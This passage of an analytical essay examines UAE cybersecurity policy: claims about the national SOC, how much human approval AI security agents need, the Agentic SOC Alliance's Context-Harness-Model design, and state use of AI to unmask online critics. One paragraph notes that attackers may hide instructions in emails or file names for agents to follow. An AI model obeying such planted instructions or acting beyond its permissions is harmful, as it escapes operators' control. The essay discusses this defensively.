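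But a drone can hit an Emirati data centre as easily as an American one. Amazon responded by moving work to its data centres in other regions, and a strict rule against sending data abroad would have made that harder. The UAE could spread its data across more sites at home, but the country is small and all of them could be within range. Estonia keeps copies of important government data abroad, in a Luxembourg facility that remains under Estonian control.

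Sovereignty matters a great deal for holding the encryption keys, reading the SOC's records and being able to switch the system off. It matters much less for threat intelligence, where the UAE is mainly paying for a foreign company's view of other countries. With a purely Emirati system, the UAE might never have received the first call about the zero-day attack.

In December, Al Kuwaiti said the UAE was strengthening its own ability to detect and respond to threats while working with partners around the world. He seems to want both, which is sensible, but his statement leaves open which systems the state must own and which it can safely buy.

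### Evidence that it works

Most of the evidence that the national system works comes from the people who run it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Says it Thwarted Cyber Attacks Targeting Energy, Aviation Sectors* (2026) reports the Council's statement in August 2026 that it had contained intrusion attempts against aviation, energy and education before the attackers could achieve their aims. The next day Ata reported Al Kuwaiti's claim that the UAE intercepts about 600,000 attacks a day without disrupting services. (The 416 attacks a second in its headline should be 416 a minute.) Neither report gives outsiders a way to check these claims.

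The UAE also has a top rating in the UN telecommunications agency's 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index. The index scores countries on things like laws, institutions, training and cooperation, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a country detects intruders quickly.

Attackers' claims are no more reliable. In April 2026 Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, said it had broken into Dubai's courts, land department and transport authority, destroyed 6 petabytes of data and stolen 149 terabytes. Paganini (2026), in *Iran-linked group Handala claims to have breached three major UAE organizations*, calls the claims unverified. There is reason to doubt them, because destroying that much data at three busy public bodies would be hard to hide. Copying 149 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would also take about two weeks at full speed. Anomaly detection is meant to catch such transfers,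 so if the theft did happen, monitoring failed seriously.

The case of the hacker who demanded $5 million in 2026 is better evidence, because Al Kuwaiti described the break-in himself. *UAE cyber security chief reveals hacker demanded more than $5m* (Khalil and Essaid, 2026) reports that the victim was a private company, although the phrase "breached key UAE systems" in a Gulf News headline sounds as if it refers to the government. So the case doesn't show that anyone broke into the government's own networks or the national SOC.

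A hacker reached the data of an organisation whose systems Al Kuwaiti called key national infrastructure. The hacker sent messages claiming to know how to get in and out of those systems, then phoned Al Kuwaiti and threatened to publish the data on the dark web. Al Kuwaiti said that cooperation between the private sector and local and international bodies had kept the data from leaking. That may well be true, but the hacker could still have a copy.

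Early warning failed if nobody had noticed the intruder before the phone call. If defenders were already watching, it partly worked, but too late to keep the hacker away from the data.

The hacker got in through a flaw that the organisation had not patched, so installing the latest updates could have prevented the attack, as could better AI. This is not an isolated problem, as half of the vulnerabilities in the UAE are more than five years old, according to a Council figure cited in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Rahman and Subramoney, 2026). Where a patch exists and the equipment can take it, installing it would do more good than detecting the next intruder a few hours sooner.

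## How much human oversight he asks for

Al Kuwaiti talks about oversight of AI itself only when he says that AI agents must stay under national control, and he doesn't say that a person must approve what an agent does. He often says that people matter more than technology, but by this he usually means that the public should be careful online or that trained staff should use AI well.

### Careful users and trained staff

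"Our first line of defence is still the community," Al Kuwaiti said in September 2026, according to Iqbal, who also reports his figure that more than 85% of cyber threats begin with a wrong click by an ordinary user. In November he ranked people first and technology second, Al Bayan reported. If the 85% figure is roughly right, teaching people to spot fake emails is well worth the money. But avoiding a wrong click only keeps an attacker out, and gives users no control over what an AI agent does on the network.

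Al Kuwaiti told a conference on AI that "the most important thing is a human being." According to Dayanand's *UAE puts tolerance at the heart of its AI and cyber resilience*, he was talking about making the public more aware of misinformation and manipulation, though the remark is easy to misread as a principle about who should be in charge.

He asks the public to do more than be careful with email. In May 2025 he urged people to pause before resharing unverified information, so that misinformation would "stop at you", as Ibrahim reports in *UAE harnesses AI to combat cybercrimes and misinformation*. In the November 2026 speech he said that the values, heritage and loyalty of Emiratis help deter threats. Loyalty might make people harder to sway with propaganda, though it doesn't help them recognise a phishing email.

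In October 2026 he told WAM that AI supports analysts, auditors and the staff of oversight bodies, and that people remain essential however far the technology advances. Al Bayan reported that he called these professionals the first line of defence too, and wanted them trained to use AI models to detect attacks. This comes closer to oversight, because an auditor who looks into a flagged invoice can decide that the software was wrong. But he was describing what AI does for the auditor, and didn't say that the auditor must agree before the software holds a payment.

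### Machine speed under national control

Al Kuwaiti made his most direct statement about controlling AI agents in December 2026. He said the UAE faces AI-supported attacks every day, so its cyber operations must respond at machine speed while staying under national control. According to Al Bayan, he added that agents should be subject to governance and accountability.

National control means that the state has authority over the systems, data and models. Human approval means that a person must authorise a particular action before the system takes it. A country can have either without the other. Suppose Emirati engineers build a model and run it in Abu Dhabi, and officials set it to disconnect any suspicious machine without human approval. The state would still control that system completely. A ministry could instead hire a foreign company whose analysts abroad approve every action, which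 would give it human approval but very little national control.

The UAE already has a chain of authority for cybersecurity. According to the government's *National Cyber Security Governance Framework*, the Council sets national policy, each emirate appoints a lead who connects local monitoring to the national SOC, and sector leads enforce standards in their own industries. This helps establish who answers for a hospital's security, but the hospital could still let an AI agent cut off its network when no one in that chain is watching.

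Governance can limit in advance what an agent may do, and accountability means that investigators can later find out what it did and who was responsible. An agent can be subject to both and still act alone.

### The Agentic SOC Alliance

Al Kuwaiti made the December statement because the Council was joining the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of mostly American technology companies. In an agentic security operations centre (SOC), AI agents do part of the triage, investigation and response. The alliance wants to write an open blueprint for running one.

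Fifteen companies founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *ExtraHop Launches Agentic SOC Alliance to Advance Autonomous Security Operations*. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, introduced the project. The other founders include the security company CrowdStrike and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. The chipmaker Nvidia joined later. Edward Amoroso, chief executive of the advisory firm TAG Infosphere and a research professor at New York University, coordinates the work.

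ExtraHop's *A Founding Member of the Agentic SOC Alliance* calls the alliance independent, but its members sell the products the blueprint would call for. ExtraHop itself supplies the kind of network data the design depends on. A government could be a useful counterweight, since it would buy such systems and have to answer for a failure.

The Council has a seat on the steering committee and co-chairs a new working group on sovereign and national cyber operations. The group will draw up requirements for government oversight, control of data and models, protection of critical infrastructure, and security of the agents. Amoroso said the Council was the first federal cybersecurity body to join.

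The alliance's design has three layers, called Context, Harness and Model. Suppose a laptop in a hospital's X-ray department starts sending large files abroad at night.

- **Context** supplies the evidence. It is a constantly updated map of devices, users and connections, and it shows whose laptop this is, what it normally does and which other machines it can reach.
- **Model** does the reasoning. It might conclude that someone is stealing patient records and propose disconnecting the laptop. Operators can replace the model with a better one without rebuilding the rest.
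- **Harness** controls what the agent may do. It checks permissions, sends a request to a person if the rules call for one, and keeps a record of every step.

Keeping permissions outside the model matters because attackers might hide instructions in an email or a file name, hoping that an agent will follow them. The agent's model may do so, but without direct access to the network controls it can only send requests to the Harness, which can reject them.

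The Harness still relies on the Context being right. If the map lists a water plant's controller as a spare test machine, the Harness will apply the rules for test machines.

Al Bayan reports that the alliance's design ensures that agents' actions are subject to human approval, but Al Kuwaiti's own statement mentions only governance and accountability. The English descriptions of the design are also looser. Enterprise AI World's *ExtraHop Creates the Agentic SOC Alliance to Validate Architectural Requirements* lists "human approval routing" among the Harness's functions, which means the software can send a request to a person. An operator could set it to send every request or hardly any.

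### What is planned and what is in use

The blueprint is still a plan. ExtraHop's chief executive, Greg Clark, called it "a starting point, not a finished one" when he launched it. According to OODA Loop's *Agentic SOC Alliance Wants To Set Rules For AI Cyber Defense*, the alliance's members intend to define a common model and test it. The Council has joined the effort to write the blueprint, but that doesn't show that the national SOC uses it. ExtraHop also says that most early AI tools for SOCs flood analysts with false alarms and miss real threats, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells a replacement.

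A separate agreement, between the Emirati security company CPX and Rilian Technologies, is closer to actual use. The companies plan to use AI agents to automate responses to threats and assess risks to critical infrastructure, Aletihad reported. CPX's chief executive, Hadi Anwar, said the deal would enable "greater autonomy for security operations centers".

Al Kuwaiti has not said how much of the national SOC's present work agents do.

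### Three cases

His position is easiest to test on particular decisions. The three below are invented.

An agent detects an outside address trying hundreds of stolen passwords on a ministry's login page and blocks it for an hour. If the block is a mistake, some legitimate users can't log in until it expires. This could affect quite a few people, because mobile operators often put many customers behind one address. But the block does little harm and anyone can undo it, so waiting for approval makes no sense. The agent's operator should still limit how many addresses it can block in an hour, because ten thousand small mistakes could shut the public out of the website.

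If ransomware appears to be spreading through a hospital at 3 a.m., isolating the whole network would stop it, but doctors would lose access to test results and patient records. Waiting twenty minutes for someone to answer the phone could let the attackers encrypt everything, including the backups. Either could hurt patients. An AI agent could immediately disconnect the infected machines and the backups, then call the manager on duty. The hospital could also decide beforehand, with its doctors, what the agent may do if nobody answers. For example, it might let the agent cut off the billing office after five minutes but never the intensive care unit.

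In the last case, an engineer logs in to a water plant from home to fix a pump. The agent mistakes the engineer for an intruder and cuts the link between the control room and the plant's equipment. Operators can no longer see tank levels or adjust the chemicals. Restoring the link may take seconds, but if the plant has shut down, restarting it could take many hours. A phone call to the engineer would have prevented this, so a person who knows the plant should approve the action. An analyst in a distant SOC may not know what the link does.

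Machine speed under national control isn't enough to decide any of these cases, because an Emirati agent that shuts the water plant's link by mistake has still acted quickly and under the state's authority.

### Whether approval is worth having

ExtraHop argues that security operations centres built around queues and escalation can keep up with attackers who work at human speed, but not with those who can use AI to find a flaw, exploit it and move through a network in minutes. Jason Dewez, security chief at the payments company Fiserv, wants "machine speed detection, containment, response, and recovery". If a person has to approve each step of the defence, the attacker may finish first.

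Approval can also become a formality. An analyst who gets 300 requests in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks. After the agent has been right 200 times in a row, most people will click "approve" without reading. The SOC then still waits for approval but gets almost no protection from it, and the analyst can be blamed when something goes wrong.

Both objections are strong against a rule that people must approve everything, but much weaker if approval depends on how harmful an action could be and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent would block an address on its own but ask before changing anything at the water plant. With fewer requests, say three a night, an analyst would have time to read them.

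Others in the UAE have proposed similar oversight. Guidance from the country's central bank, as described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, has three models of human oversight and matches the level of involvement to the risk for consumers. In one model, the AI only recommends, and a person has full authority to approve or reject. Debo Zhang, who runs the phone maker Honor's business in the Gulf, would let government AI agents fully automate routine paperwork but keep a person involved in payments, legal rights and sensitive data, according to Alzaabi (2026), in *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts*.

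Such a rule is harder to write for a network than for a bank loan. Disconnecting a server may do little harm on Friday but be disastrous on Monday, when the payroll runs. An agent can also take twenty steps that are each harmless but together do serious damage. The hospital case shows that waiting is sometimes more dangerous than acting. So someone has to sort the actions in advance for each organisation and keep the list up to date. That's tedious, but it seems clearly better than approving everything or nothing.

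Al Kuwaiti has not stated a rule of this kind in any of his reported remarks. The Council's AI security policy comes closest. It requires "human oversight in critical decision-making" and an automated framework for responding to security incidents that involve AI, according to the UAE government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*. The two requirements are compatible if people oversee the critical decisions and software handles the rest, but the government's summary doesn't define "critical". It would help if the Council published a few examples between cutting off a hospital, which is surely critical, and blocking one address, which surely isn't. Attackers would learn little from them beyond which actions are likely to involve a delay.

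### Who oversees the state

National control can protect the UAE from a foreign supplier, and perhaps from an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but it doesn't protect anyone if the state itself misuses AI. This matters because Al Kuwaiti counts some speech as a cyber threat.

In May 2025 he told the Arab Media Summit in Dubai that AI can analyse writing patterns and posting behaviour to find the real source of malicious online activity, whether a person or a bot. He counted insults, slander and defamation as cybercrimes alongside blackmail and ransomware, as Ibrahim reported. He also called spreading rumours to destabilise society a form of cyberterrorism.

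Such software generally compares the spelling, punctuation, favourite phrases and posting hours of an anonymous account with those of accounts whose owners are known, then estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote both. This can work well for exposing a network of bots that post the same text every ten minutes, but it is much less reliable for identifying one author in a whole country. If the software wrongly matched only one person in 10,000, it would still point to about 1,000 innocent people in a population of 10 million. These mistakes can do more harm than wrongly blocking a laptop, which is back online the same day, because a wrongly accused person may be detained for weeks.

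In November 2026 Al Kuwaiti announced that the authorities had detected more than 200 accounts on X, Instagram and other platforms and taken action against them. According to Al Bayan, he said the accounts spread rumours, harmed the state's reputation and misled the public. Al Bayan doesn't report what the action was, who took it or whether AI found the accounts. Misleading the public involves falsehood, but a true story can also harm the state's reputation.

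The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) is similarly broad. It covers content that would "decrease the public's confidence" in how any government authority does its job, which an accurate article about a hacked ministry could do. The law may therefore discourage the independent reporting that would let outsiders check Al Kuwaiti's claims.

Human rights organisations have objected to the law from the start. Access Now's *Joint statement on the UAE's adoption of Federal Decree Law No. 34* said it "severely threatens and unduly restricts" freedom of expression. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* says the government uses the law to silence dissent, and describes invasive surveillance at home and abroad. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* reports arrests for peaceful online activity, and says the authorities and their supporters themselves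 spread disinformation.

The criticism grew during the war. Between 3 March and 8 April 2026 the authorities announced the arrest or detention of at least 375 people, many of them over images of the attacks, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026). Some images were fabricated, but others were real. Meta restricted 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts at the UAE's request, even though it found they hadn't broken its rules. Police also arrested a British flight attendant who had sent a photo of a drone in a private message, according to ADHRB's *In the UAE, a Private Message Can Cost You Everything* (2026).

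Amnesty doesn't link Al Kuwaiti or the Council to the arrests, or report that AI identified anyone. It does mention reports that police went door to door inspecting phones. The Council's documented role was to warn people against sharing rumours and urge them to rely on official channels, according to Ata in *UAE cybersecurity council warns against spreading rumours and unverified news*.

The government says the restrictions protect people. Its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jamal Al Musharakh, rejected the UN human rights office's criticism as a "misdiagnosis" and called the measures lawful and proportionate, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE regrets UN body's 'misdiagnosis' of restrictions on filming*. The government argued in its statement that sharing such footage can disrupt rescue work and put civilians in more danger. The ambassador to Britain, Mansoor Abulhoul, said the authorities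 wanted to stop Iran from using the clips as propaganda, according to The National's *Curbing online clips of Iranian attacks necessary in 'time of war'* (2026). In its *Law on Combatting Rumours and Cybercrimes*, the government also presents the cybercrime law as protection against fraud and invasions of privacy.

The safety argument is a good one for live footage of a missile strike, which can show the attacker where the missile landed. Amnesty accepts that states may restrict some speech in wartime if the law is precise and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. But the safety argument doesn't apply to an account whose offence is making the state look bad, and it hardly seems to justify arresting someone over a photo sent to friends.

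The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* reports that, as of September 2025, the UAE had no laws on the use of AI in criminal proceedings. Non-binding guidelines say that humans should make the final decision, with AI assisting. If software matched someone to a post by their writing style, they would have to challenge the match under the ordinary rules of criminal procedure. The case for machine speed is also weakest here, because police can usually wait a day for a judge to examine the evidence about who wrote a post, whereas malware can spread through a hospital in minutes.
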